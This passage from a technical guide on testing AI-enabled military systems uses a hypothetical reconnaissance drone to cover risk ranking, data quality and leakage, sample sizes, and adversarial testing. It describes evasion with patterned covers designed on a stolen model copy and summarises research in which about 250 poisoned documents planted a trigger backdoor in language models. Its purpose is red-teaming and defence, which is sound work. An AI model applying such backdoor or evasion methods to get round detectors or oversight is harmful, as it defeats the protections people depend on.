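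A five-by-five matrix can rate a risk with a smaller average loss above one with a larger average loss. The Department of War guide bases its matrix on a NIST table in which moderate likelihood and moderate impact make a moderate risk, while low likelihood and high impact make a low one. Suppose a programme defined moderate likelihood as 10% to 50% and moderate impact as losing 10% to 30% of vehicles, with low likelihood as the next band down and high impact as the next band up. An 11% chance of losing 12% of vehicles would be a moderate risk, with an average loss of 1.3%. A 9% chance of losing half of them would be a low risk, with an average loss of 4.5%. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that risk matrices are generally prone to such reversals.

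The objection is correct and is a good reason to use measured rates wherever they exist. A matrix is still useful for a first sort, especially in an early wargame, when participants have little except their own judgement. The programme should keep the estimates behind each cell so that it can replace them as test results arrive, and it should not make close decisions based on the colour of a cell.

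The probability of an attack is a harder problem because it is a guess, and multiplying a measured miss rate by a guess gives a result that looks as reliable as the measurement. Attackers also respond to defences, so attacks don't have a stable frequency as snow does. A range helps, but the range for planted images is too wide to settle the ranking.

The group can instead calculate how likely access would have to be for planted images and snow to cause equal average losses. With the other figures unchanged, the answer is 7.5%. Intelligence staff may be unable to say whether the actual chance is 3% or 5%, but they may be able to say whether it is clearly above or below 7.5%. The group can also leave out the chance of access and report that, if an attacker reached the store, the unit would fail to report 20% of marked vehicles. Officials can then apply their own view of the threat.

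Reporting the risk this way makes it easy to compare a pessimistic estimate of one risk with an average estimate of another. If the group assumes a highly capable adversary who is certain to get in, planted images cause a 20% loss, which seems far worse than the 1.5% loss from snow. But the snow figure is based on average weather. If the group is equally pessimistic about snow and assumes the opponent always moves in it, the loss is 15%, which is fairly close to 20%. Most of the apparent difference came from being pessimistic about only one of the risks.

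Double counting is easier to deal with. The model might miss a marked vehicle in snow for both reasons, so adding 1.5% and 1.0% counts some misses twice. The correct total is 2.47%, so the error is too small to matter. Double counting would be much more serious if the cyber team listed "unauthorised change to the retraining store" and the AI team listed "model ignores marked vehicles" as separate risks. These are the beginning and end of the same chain of events, so adding them would double the estimated risk. Each chain should have one entry, with figures from both teams.

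A shared cause can also make the total too low. The calculation assumes that the analyst misses half of the unflagged vehicles in any weather. If snow also makes vehicles hard for people to see, the analyst might miss 80% of them, and the loss from snow would rise from 1.5% to 2.4%. Operational testers should therefore measure the analyst and the model together in the same conditions, because separate averages would not show that both miss more vehicles in snow.

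### Attack trees and hazard analysis

Two other methods can help the group find causes and work out how they lead to harm. An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts with an attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it. For the drone, the goal might be to keep a convoy from being reported. One branch would be to fit patterned covers to the vehicles, and another would be to plant images in the training data. The second branch works only if the attacker gets into the data store, the images get past the data checks, and the unit loads the retrained model.

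If the group estimates how much effort each step takes or how likely it is to succeed, it can calculate which route is easiest for the attacker, which helps when choosing fixes. If planting images would take months and making covers would take a few days, restricting access to the store might do little to protect the mission, because a sensible attacker would use the covers anyway. The calculation for planted images is in effect only one branch of such a tree, so it does not show the alternatives.

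Attack trees start with an attacker's goal, so they leave out natural causes such as snow. Safety engineers use fault trees, which have the same logic but start with an unwanted event. A group could draw one tree for "a vehicle goes unreported" and include both attacks and natural causes, but it would contain only the causes the group thought of. The Department of War guide describes an effort to build a library of attack scenarios that programmes can reuse, which should help with attacks on familiar components. The library is at an early stage, and programmes would need a similar collection of AI failures that involve no attacker.

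System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is a better way to find natural causes and attacks together. It treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For each control action, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, stopped it too soon or continued it too long. They then look for what might cause each of these errors. William Young and Leveson adapted the method for security as STPA-Sec, which adds deliberate interference to the possible causes.

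In the drone system, the analyst controls whether a vehicle is reported, and the model's flags are part of the analyst's feedback. One unsafe outcome is that the analyst does not report a vehicle that is there, likely because no flag appeared and the analyst concluded that the road was empty. Snow, planted images, a raised detection threshold and a frozen video feed could all lead to this mistake. The method analyses these causes together, without anyone first having to classify each as a cyber risk or an AI risk.

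STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether winter footage or tighter access to the store is the better use of money. It also takes a long time on a large system. For the drone, the most useful combination is probably a simple control diagram to find the causes, an attack tree for the few attacks that need several steps, and the calculation to compare fixes. Even with the diagram alone, testers would know to check whether analysts keep watching the video when the model has flagged nothing.

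## Testing the data an AI component depends on

A programme needs to know the model's miss rate to compare the risk from snow with the risk from planted images. Testers measure it by running the model on footage in which people have marked every vehicle, then comparing the model's flags with those marks. If the marks are wrong or the footage contains no snow, the miss rate will be wrong, and so will any ranking of risks that uses it.

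Bad training data teach the model the wrong thing, and bad test data can hide the mistake, which is especially hard to notice when both have the same fault. For example, if the contractor's labellers never marked vehicles under trees, the model would learn to ignore them, and a test against labels from the same team would count each miss as a correct answer.

### How data go wrong

Label errors can be very common. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, audited SULAND, a public academic dataset of 33,771 video frames for training software to find two types of landmine. They went through it frame by frame and redrew the boxes that mark the mines, and three reviewers then voted on each change. Outside the separate American footage, only 62% of the original boxes matched a corrected one, and the originals marked only 51% of the mines in the corrected version. (A match required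 the same mine type and an overlap of at least half the boxes' combined area, so some of the mismatches were badly placed boxes.)

These errors had a large effect on test scores. Five detectors trained on the corrected labels averaged 87.5 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure when scored against the corrected test labels. The same detections averaged 43.0 against the original test labels, so a programme relying on those could have rejected a good detector. The original files for the American footage also swapped the codes for the two mine types. Correcting only the codes raised the average score of detectors trained on the original labels from 10.1 to 35.0. A tester who saw only the lower score might have attributed it to the change of country.

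Official audits of military datasets do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether defence programmes have fewer label errors, though they may check more carefully than a small academic project can. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda (2025) identified 18 recurring types of error in the car industry, some of which, such as ambiguous instructions and poor hand-offs between companies, are not the labellers' fault. Relabelling does not help for long if the instructions stay the same.

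Correctly labelled data can still have gaps, like the drone's missing winter footage, or contain conditions in the wrong proportions. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental test of AI describes "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes that are not there because its training pictures contained too many of them. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with several simple types of model, in which skewed data could raise or lower performance and adding data did not always remove the effect.

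The contractor could fill the winter gap with synthetic data, such as summer footage with computer-generated snow. The model might, however, learn patterns found only in the synthetic images. If the software put snow on the ground but left vehicle roofs bare, the model might learn to recognise vehicles by their bare roofs. The guidebook recommends checking that real and synthetic data vary in similar ways, and watching for differences in how the model performs on the two. Both checks require some real winter footage.

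Leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, makes a model look better than it is. It happens easily with video, because a random split of the frames puts near-identical neighbours in both the training and test sets. Lekhak and colleagues cite a landmine study by Baur and colleagues in which accuracy was 99.3% on partially withheld data but 71.5% on completely withheld data. Leakage may explain some of the difference, but the completely withheld scenes may also have been harder.

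If nobody knows where the data came from, testers cannot rule out any of these faults or check whether their own test footage was in the training set. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has noted concerns that vendors selling AI to federal agencies may be training their models on flawed data.

### Who may see each dataset

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 keeps its four datasets apart partly to prevent leakage, and it gives testers more access than developers.

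| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Teaching the model | Developers and testers | Testers need to know which conditions the model has already seen |
| **Validation** | Checking learning and tuning settings | Developers and testers | Developers choose settings that do well on these data, so testers should expect the scores to be flattering |
| **Test** | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers | Both sides can reproduce the same measurement |
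| **Independent test** | Judging operational performance | Testers and a trusted agent, but not developers | Developers cannot adjust the model to suit data they have never seen |

The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint the trusted agent, who helps build and maintain the test data. The independent set must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs.

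The manual requires that the independent set share no "common instance" with the other sets. Read literally, this rule is too weak for video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart can be nearly identical but still count as separate instances. For the drone, testers should keep all footage from the same flight, and preferably from the same location, in one set, so that the same truck in the same field never appears in both training and test data.

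The guidebook describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the original data for testing, some of it for independent testers, and advises checking that the portions are statistically similar. Test data chosen this way would not reveal the drone's winter problem, because it would also come from the summer footage. The manual's approach is better for operational test, since it requires the independent set to include conditions unlike those in training. But the guidebook warns that a test set can be too different from the training data, in which case the model fails and testers learn little about why.

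Testers can report results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately, as Lekhak and colleagues did for 35 detectors trained on Italian footage. The detector that did best on Italian test footage scored 90.8, but a slower one did best on American footage. The slower detector scored 88.0 on the Italian footage and 79.9 on the American. Most of the fast detectors scored below about 53 on the American footage. A programme that tested only in familiar conditions would probably have bought the wrong detector for unfamiliar ones.

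An independent test set also becomes less useful with repeated use, because each time testers report which vehicles the model missed, the contractor can collect similar footage and retrain. The manual suggests enlarging the set over time, which helps. Testers can also report failures by type of condition without handing over the images, and keep some footage unused until the final test.

### Verification and validation

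Pentagon policy requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit the data used to develop and assess a model. In the guidebook's terms, verification checks whether the data are sound, and validation checks whether they fit the mission. The last column gives example checks for the drone.

| | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Are the data correct and correctly labelled? | Relabel a random sample and count the disagreements |
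| | Are the format and scale right? | Compare image size and colour range with the drone's camera |
| | Are the data relevant, and sufficient in quantity and variety? | Count the examples of each vehicle type |
| | Are they free from poisoning and unwanted bias? | Look for markings that tend to appear with missing labels |
| **Validation** | Do they cover the whole mission? | List the expected conditions and look for missing ones |
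| | Are they statistically representative? | Compare how often vehicles appear with footage from exercises |
| | Do the labels include everything that matters to the mission? | Check that they separate military trucks from civilian ones |
| | Are synthetic data equivalent to real data in use? | Compare the model's misses in real and synthetic snow |
| | Has the programme dealt with secrecy, privacy and ownership? | Confirm who may hold and share the footage |

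The drone's summer footage could pass every verification check and still fail validation. Winter footage from the right area would also be of little use if it failed verification because of wrong labels. Verification is easier to plan because testers can do much of it without knowing the mission. Validation requires users to describe where and how the unit will fly.

Accreditation is formal approval of the data for a stated use. If the unit moved from northern Europe to a desert, the programme would have to consider whether the approval still applied. According to the guidebook, testers are expected to insist on being the approving authority for independent test data. It also says that measures of how well data match the operating environment are "generally lacking", so early decisions will rest on expert judgement. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the Pentagon had not yet issued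 guidance on how to meet the policy for data.

### What a data card should record

A data card is a short document that records where a dataset came from and what developers did to it. The manual requires the test plan to include data cards, and the guidebook lists what they should ideally contain. A card is useful to a tester only if its entries are specific enough to check, as in these invented examples for the drone.

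| What to record | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Source and contact** | Various aerial imagery | 212 flights by the contractor and one public collection, with a named contact for each |
| **Original purpose** | Research | The contractor filmed for this programme; the public images were for traffic counting |
| **Date of collection** | Recent | May to September 2025 |
| **Contents and labels** | Military vehicles | Six vehicle types, with example images and the rule for partly hidden vehicles |
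| **Changes and synthetic data** | Standard processing | Frames reduced to half size; 8% have computer-generated fog |
| **Known limitations** | None known | No snow and few flights at dusk |

A tester would know from the dates alone to ask about winter. The traffic-counting images may present another problem, because they probably show vehicles on roads and few in fields or under trees.

It is also useful for the card to record a measured label error rate, with the method used to find it, and the flight each frame came from. The guidebook's list does not explicitly mention either. Without the flight information, nobody can keep frames from the same flight together or count independent trials. Testers should also check a sample of the entries against the data, since the card is the developer's own account.

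### Measuring coverage of conditions

Testers of conventional software can measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure does not suit neural networks because what matters is the input, as Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Combinatorial coverage measures the input data instead, by counting how many combinations of conditions it contains.

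Suppose the programme describes the drone's footage by five conditions: ground surface, light, altitude, vehicle type and concealment. Each has four settings; the ground, for example, can be grass, sand, mud or snow. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations, probably too many to film. But there are only 10 ways to choose two conditions, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, which makes 160 pairs in total. A single clip has one setting for every condition and so covers 10 pairs. Covering all 160 pairs therefore takes at least 16 clips, and a standard statistical design called an orthogonal array achieves this minimum.

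Covering all pairs means that every combination of two settings, such as snow with low light, appears in at least one clip, but it does not show that the model works. Only four of the 16 clips would contain snow. If the model missed 30% of vehicles in snow, there would be a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that it found the vehicle in all four. The 16 clips would also contain only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three settings, so a failure that occurred only when snow, low light and camouflage netting were all present would probably go unnoticed. The measure also does not cover any condition that nobody listed.

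A high coverage score can also be misleading. A dataset with no snow lacks only the 16 pairs that include snow, so it covers 144 of the 160 pairs, or 90%. The list of missing pairs is much more useful than the percentage, because every pair on it includes snow.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises combinatorial approaches for ignoring the statistical nature of AI. This is a good reason not to use combinatorial coverage as a measure of performance, but it can still help find gaps. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues used coverage to choose test sets of handwritten digits that were hard for models. Aerial video is much harder to describe with a short list of conditions, so the method's usefulness will depend heavily on how well the programme chooses those conditions.

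### How many trials are enough

Once testers have the right conditions, they need enough examples to estimate a failure rate. Suppose the model finds all 300 vehicles in a test. Its true miss rate may not be zero, because a model that occasionally misses vehicles could have been lucky. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate p at which a clean run of 300 would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

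If a test produces no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that the rate is below 0.1%. With 300 trials, a single miss would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 300 frames could be ten seconds of the same truck. A model that finds the truck in one frame will probably find it in the next, so the other 299 frames add little information. If they add none, the test amounts to one trial, and the upper bound is 95%.

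Suppose instead that the 300 frames come from 10 passes over different vehicles, with 30 frames each. If all the frames in a pass succeed or fail together, there are 10 trials and the bound is 26%. If the correlation between frames in a pass is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics gives about 19 effective trials and a bound of roughly 14%. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so the safe choice is to count each pass as one trial. Passes may not be independent either if they all took place on the same sunny afternoon.

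The landmine dataset's Italian test set has 1,006 frames with mines, but they come from only six folders of video. For a detector that missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.3% if each frame counted as one trial, but 39% if each folder did.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, raise the more fundamental objection that the bound applies only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. People who build image datasets almost never sample at random; they choose categories and then collect whatever images are convenient. A larger dataset collected the same way has the same bias. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation and that evaluators should instead examine how a model reaches its decisions.

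They are right that 300 successes on convenient footage do not establish a 1% miss rate in war. But their alternative is difficult to apply when engineers cannot trace a model's reasoning, and withheld data are still useful for revealing failures, as the American landmine footage showed. They also accept that some samples, such as every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, can be treated as random under certain assumptions. A unit could similarly record all its flights during an exercise and draw test clips from them at random. The test report should then state that the bound on the miss rate applies to flights like those in the exercise.

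### Where data testing meets cyber testing

The manual's definition of poisoning includes tampering with validation and test data as well as training data. Someone who removed the hardest clips from the independent set would make the model appear to perform better without changing the model itself. The cyber test should therefore cover the trusted agent's data store as well as the contractor's.

Cyber testers can find out who can read or change a data store and whether the system records changes. They can also test integrity checks, which usually compare a file's digital fingerprint with one recorded earlier. A match shows that the file is almost certainly unchanged since then, but not that it was correct originally. The swapped mine codes in the landmine dataset would have passed such a check, as would images that an attacker planted before the contractor downloaded them.

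Relabelling a random sample gives a good estimate of how often a common error occurs, but it is likely to miss a rare one. If an attacker changed 10 labels among 50,000 images, a random sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of including any of them. Checking the data against fingerprints recorded before the attack would reveal all 10, provided the fingerprints were stored where the attacker could not alter them.

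Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has handled them, is useful to both teams. The drone programme could record a fingerprint of each batch of footage on the data card at delivery, then add an entry whenever someone relabels or removes images. Cyber testers could compare the card with the store's access log. A change in the log with no matching entry on the card might be an attack or only poor record-keeping, but the programme should investigate it before using the data to train or test a model.

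## Testing against deliberate attacks on the model

An opponent who cannot get into the drone programme's data stores can still attack the finished model, for example by fitting vehicles with covers that confuse it. The Department of Defense manual on operational test of AI requires realistic survivability testing to include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction.

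The requirement appears under live fire test, a heading that an AI team might skip. Live fire testers normally shoot at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew survive. To test a model's survivability, they attack its data, its inputs or the model itself. A separate passage lists adversarial attacks as something that tests of the model "may" include, so a planner who read only that passage could wrongly treat them as optional. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on developmental test of autonomous systems also lists adversarial testing among its methods, so a programme can begin this work long before operational test.

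### What the five terms mean

The manual's glossary defines poisoning roughly as tampering with training or test data, and evasion roughly as crafting an input so that a trained model gets it wrong.

The glossary is less helpful on interrogation. It defines the term as querying an AI system to obtain information or responses, which would include ordinary use. In a survivability test, interrogation should mean sending the model many inputs and studying its outputs to find weaknesses.

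The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is a use of AI rather than an attack on it. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses "model extraction" for attempts to learn a model's architecture or parameters by querying it. In a test plan, extraction should also include copying the model file and recovering information about the training data.

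The manual does not define counter-AI techniques. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing from the Pentagon research agency DARPA (Bastian, 2025), uses the phrase for a mixture of physical, electronic, cyber and AI methods. On that reading, the phrase covers the other four terms and anything they leave out. For instance, an opponent might jam the drone's video link, or present the camera with scenes that take so long to process that flags reach the analyst late.

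### What the attacker must reach and know

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when in the model's life they happen, and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or learn confidential information about the model or its data. Capabilities include control over the training data, the source code or the inputs the model receives in use. The attacker has full knowledge of the model in a white-box attack, little or none in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack.

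| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the test measures | Possible failure criterion for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evasion** | Control over what the camera sees; knowledge of the model, or a similar one, helps | Vehicles found with and without the attack | The unit reports fewer than 85% of disguised vehicles |
| **Poisoning** | A way to add or change training or test data | Misses caused by the planted data, and whether data checks find them | Planted images get into a release candidate unnoticed and hide marked vehicles |
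| **Interrogation** | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | What testers learn from a set number of queries | Testers find a dependable blind spot within that number |
| **Extraction** | Many queries, or access to the model file | Whether attacks designed on the copy work on the original | The copy lets testers design a successful disguise |
| **Other counter-AI techniques** | Varies; jamming needs a transmitter in range | Lost or late flags | Flags arrive too late for the unit to act |

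These criteria are invented, but a programme should agree its own before the test. Otherwise, the contractor can argue afterwards that any successful attack was unrealistic.

The drone has no public interface to which an opponent could send images, but units lose small drones. An opponent who recovered one could query its model by showing the camera as many scenes as they liked, or could try to copy the model from the drone's storage. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can typically evade a classifier after fewer than 1,000 queries.

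Testers should attack the compressed version of the model that runs on the aircraft, because Vassilev and colleagues warn that storing a model's numbers less precisely can make it more vulnerable. A programme also should not assume that adding a thermal camera would protect the model, because researchers have defeated models that combine several kinds of input, sometimes by attacking only one kind.

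A taxonomy helps a planner check for gaps, but it does not show how one attack leads to another. For that, planners can use ATLAS, a knowledge base maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS arranges attackers' techniques by purpose, from reconnaissance and gaining access to the final effect, and includes case studies. In one case cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers trained a stand-in for a company's email-protection model and used what they learned from it to evade the real system. In the manual's terms, they combined interrogation, extraction and evasion. Testing each attack separately might miss the sequence an opponent would use.

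### Measuring an attack

Testers commonly use two measures. For attacks that hide vehicles from the drone, they are:

accuracy under attack = vehicles the model still finds ÷ all vehicles attacked

attack success rate = vehicles the attack makes the model miss ÷ vehicles the model found without the attack

Suppose recorded footage contains 200 vehicles and the model normally finds 180 of them. Testers alter the images to imitate patterned covers, and the model then finds 72, all among the original 180. Accuracy under attack is 72 ÷ 200, or 36%. The model misses 108 of the 180 vehicles it found before, so the attack success rate is 108 ÷ 180, or 60%.

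Some reports count every miss as a success for the attacker, including vehicles the model would have missed anyway. Here that would raise the figure only from 60% to 64%, but the difference is much larger for a poor model. If the model normally found 100 of the 200 vehicles and the attack reduced this to 90, the attack success rate would be 10%, but counting every miss would give 55%. Reports should therefore say which vehicles they counted. Testers also need to count false flags separately, because an opponent may prefer to swamp the analyst with decoys.

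Both measures depend on how much effort the attacker makes. If each new pattern has a 10% chance of working well, independently of the others, an opponent who tries ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one good pattern. Testers who tried only one would probably report that the model resisted the attack.

An attack success rate of 60% means little without the test conditions. A more useful result would be "60% when the attackers had a full copy of the model, tried ten patterns, and covered no more than a third of the vehicle". The result should also include the failed attempts, since they show how much work the successful attack took.

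### One event for two teams

In a joint test event, the cyber team can establish how much access an opponent could realistically get, and the AI team can measure what the opponent could do to the model with that access. Both teams then work with the operational testers to measure the effect on the mission.

An opponent might recover a lost drone, copy its model and use the copy to design vehicle covers that fool the model. Designing and making these covers may take weeks, so the AI team cannot wait for the cyber team to finish before starting its own work. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the model's architecture and trained parameters. With that access, the AI team can prepare covers in advance for several levels of opponent access. The cyber results then show which of those covers a real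 opponent could have made.

In this hypothetical test, the cyber team receives a drone as an opponent might find it and copies the model from unencrypted storage within two days. The AI team has brought two patterned vehicle covers, one designed using a public vehicle detector and the other using the drone's own model, along with a plain cover of the same size and colour. Any cover hides part of the vehicle, so without the plain one the team could attribute missed detections to the pattern that any cover would have caused.

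The unit flies 60 passes over each kind of vehicle. The analysts do not know which covers are in use.

| Vehicle | Access the opponent needs | Model flags | Analysts report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No cover** | None | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
| **Plain cover** | None | 48 (80%) | 54 (90%) |
| **Pattern from a public detector** | None | 36 (60%) | 48 (80%) |
| **Pattern from the drone's own model** | A copy of the model | 12 (20%) | 36 (60%) |

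Nobody can fly exactly the same pass twice, so the testers compare groups of passes. The pattern from the public detector reduces flags from 48 with the plain cover to 36, an attack success rate of 25%. The pattern from the stolen model has a success rate of 75%. The effect on the mission is smaller because the analysts spot half of the vehicles the model does not flag.

Suppose the programme requires the unit to report 85% of disguised vehicles. Encrypting the drone's storage might prevent the theft, but an opponent could still use the public detector, and the unit would report only 80%. If the analysts instead reviewed more unflagged video and halved their misses, the unit would report 90% of vehicles with the public-detector pattern but only 80% of those with the stolen-model pattern. The programme would therefore need both fixes, which neither team could have worked out from its own results.

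Sixty passes are too few to settle the results close to the required 85%. Even if the passes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for 48 reports runs from about 68% to 88%, which includes 85%. For 36 reports, it runs from about 47% to 71%, so the system clearly falls short of the requirement under the stolen-model attack.

If the cyber team had failed to copy the model, the AI team should still have flown the last cover and labelled the result "assumed access". One team's failure in two days would be weak evidence that a hostile state could not succeed in six months.

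### How many poisoned examples are enough

The teams can divide a poisoning test in the same way. Cyber testers find out how many images an attacker could plant in the training data, and AI testers retrain a copy of the model with that many poisoned images to measure the effect. Recent work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their percentage of the training data, the figure planners often use.

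Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

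The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The model behaved normally when the prompt contained no trigger or only a similar phrase. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack.

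They also gave a finished chat model a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, so that it would answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. Of their experiments, this one most resembles a drone contractor retraining an existing detector on new footage.

If image detectors behave similarly, an attacker might not need to plant more images in a larger dataset, so collecting more footage could make poisoning harder to find. Suppose 250 planted images are enough. In a dataset of 50,000, a random check of 300 images has about a 78% chance of including at least one of them. In a dataset of a million, the chance falls to about 7%.

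But the experiments do not establish that 250 images would compromise the drone. They involved language models and a few simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally add. The programme should find the number for its own detector by retraining copies of it with different quantities of harmless planted images. For each quantity, testers should record how often the model misses vehicles with the chosen marking and whether it still detects other vehicles normally, because a backdoor that spoiled normal performance would be much easier to notice.

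This test measures how vulnerable the training process is, but it cannot show whether someone has already planted images with a different marking. Some tools try to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the finished model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these tools generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. A clean result from such a tool is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

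### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 to build an AI red team that would serve as a model for the Pentagon. Bastian, the programme manager, argued that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying or using such teams, and that no test ground existed for their combined cyber and physical work. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and US Cyber Command among the programme's partners.

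The plan allows for attacks at eight points. The first is the physical surroundings where a system collects its training data, and others include the sensors, the database, the model and the data feed the model uses in operation. The team attacks an autonomous ground vehicle in the first exercise and an autonomous drone in the second. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The main measure is average speed for the ground vehicle and the share of successful reconnaissance or strike missions for the drone.

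SABER's rules are much like those of the joint event described above. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must gain access as part of the attack, for instance by hacking a sensor to corrupt its images or placing a printed patch in the area. The organisers vary how much the team knows, from white-box access to "hidden-box" access, which apparently means no view of the model. They also plan to test poisoned data pipelines.

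However, SABER counts only effects on the AI. If a red team only shut down the drone's ground station, that would be out of scope, even though the mission would still fail. A defence programme that copied SABER would still need ordinary cyber tests.

Bastian proposes a single score for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled for comparison, and the three weights (θ) add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. The programme aims to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

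This score is useful for managing research but would be a poor pass mark for a weapon. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves mission success (P = 0.5), with T = 0.4 and C = 0.6, so that R is 2. If the team later makes the same attack faster and cheaper, with T = 0.2 and C = 0.35, R rises by 43% to 2.86, even though the attack does no more harm to the mission. A test report should give the three figures separately, because a commander needs to know how much damage an attack does and how easily an opponent could repeat it.

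These documents describe plans rather than results. The programme was due to last 24 months, its exercises require security clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. Other programmes may therefore learn more from working with its partners than from its public findings.

### Laboratory attacks in field conditions

The main objection to spending heavily on this kind of testing is that the risks on the battlefield could turn out to be small. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have usually demonstrated attacks in laboratories. On a battlefield, dust, distance and movement could ruin a carefully designed pattern. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown, and DARPA uses this same uncertainty to argue for the programme.

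Physical tests support part of this objection. In an experiment published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a different sign. The attack worked in every laboratory image. It was less reliable when filmed from a moving car, but still worked in 84.8% of video frames. However, the researchers had full knowledge of the classifier, and frames from the same drive are not independent trials.

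The drone's model would probably be harder to deceive than a classifier. A classifier only labels what is in the picture, but the drone's model also has to find vehicles anywhere in it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that such a detector is harder to deceive because the attacker has to defeat it in many overlapping regions of different sizes. The pattern also has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Researchers have built physical attacks on detectors despite these difficulties, so the drone's model still needs to be tested on the aircraft.

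Real attackers may not need such sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector, mostly with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. For the drone, the equivalents are mud, branches and ordinary camouflage nets. These much cheaper materials belong in the test alongside the patterned covers.

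A model that resists every known attack may still be unsafe, because defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods of detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 proposed defences. Many of these defences had looked effective when their developers tested them against weaker attacks.

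Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with the correct labels to the training data, has held up better than most defences. But it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Testers should therefore measure the drone's ordinary miss rate again after the contractor uses adversarial training, since a model that resists patterned covers might miss more uncovered vehicles.

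A programme needs both field tests and adaptive attacks because they address different doubts. If a disguise works in a flight test, the model has a real weakness, but a disguise may also fail only because it was badly designed. Testers can use recorded footage to try many more disguises than they could afford to print, then test the best few in flight. If the contractor responds by training the model on those disguises, the testers should design new ones against the retrained model, because an opponent would do the same.

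## General-purpose and generative models from outside suppliers

The contractor built the drone's detector for this programme, to do one job. Suppose the ground station now gets an assistant built on a commercial company's large language model. The assistant searches the unit's files and incoming messages, answers the analyst's questions, drafts vehicle reports and can order another flight. The model is generative, meaning it produces new text or other content, and general-purpose, because nobody trained it for this mission.

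### What the rules leave out

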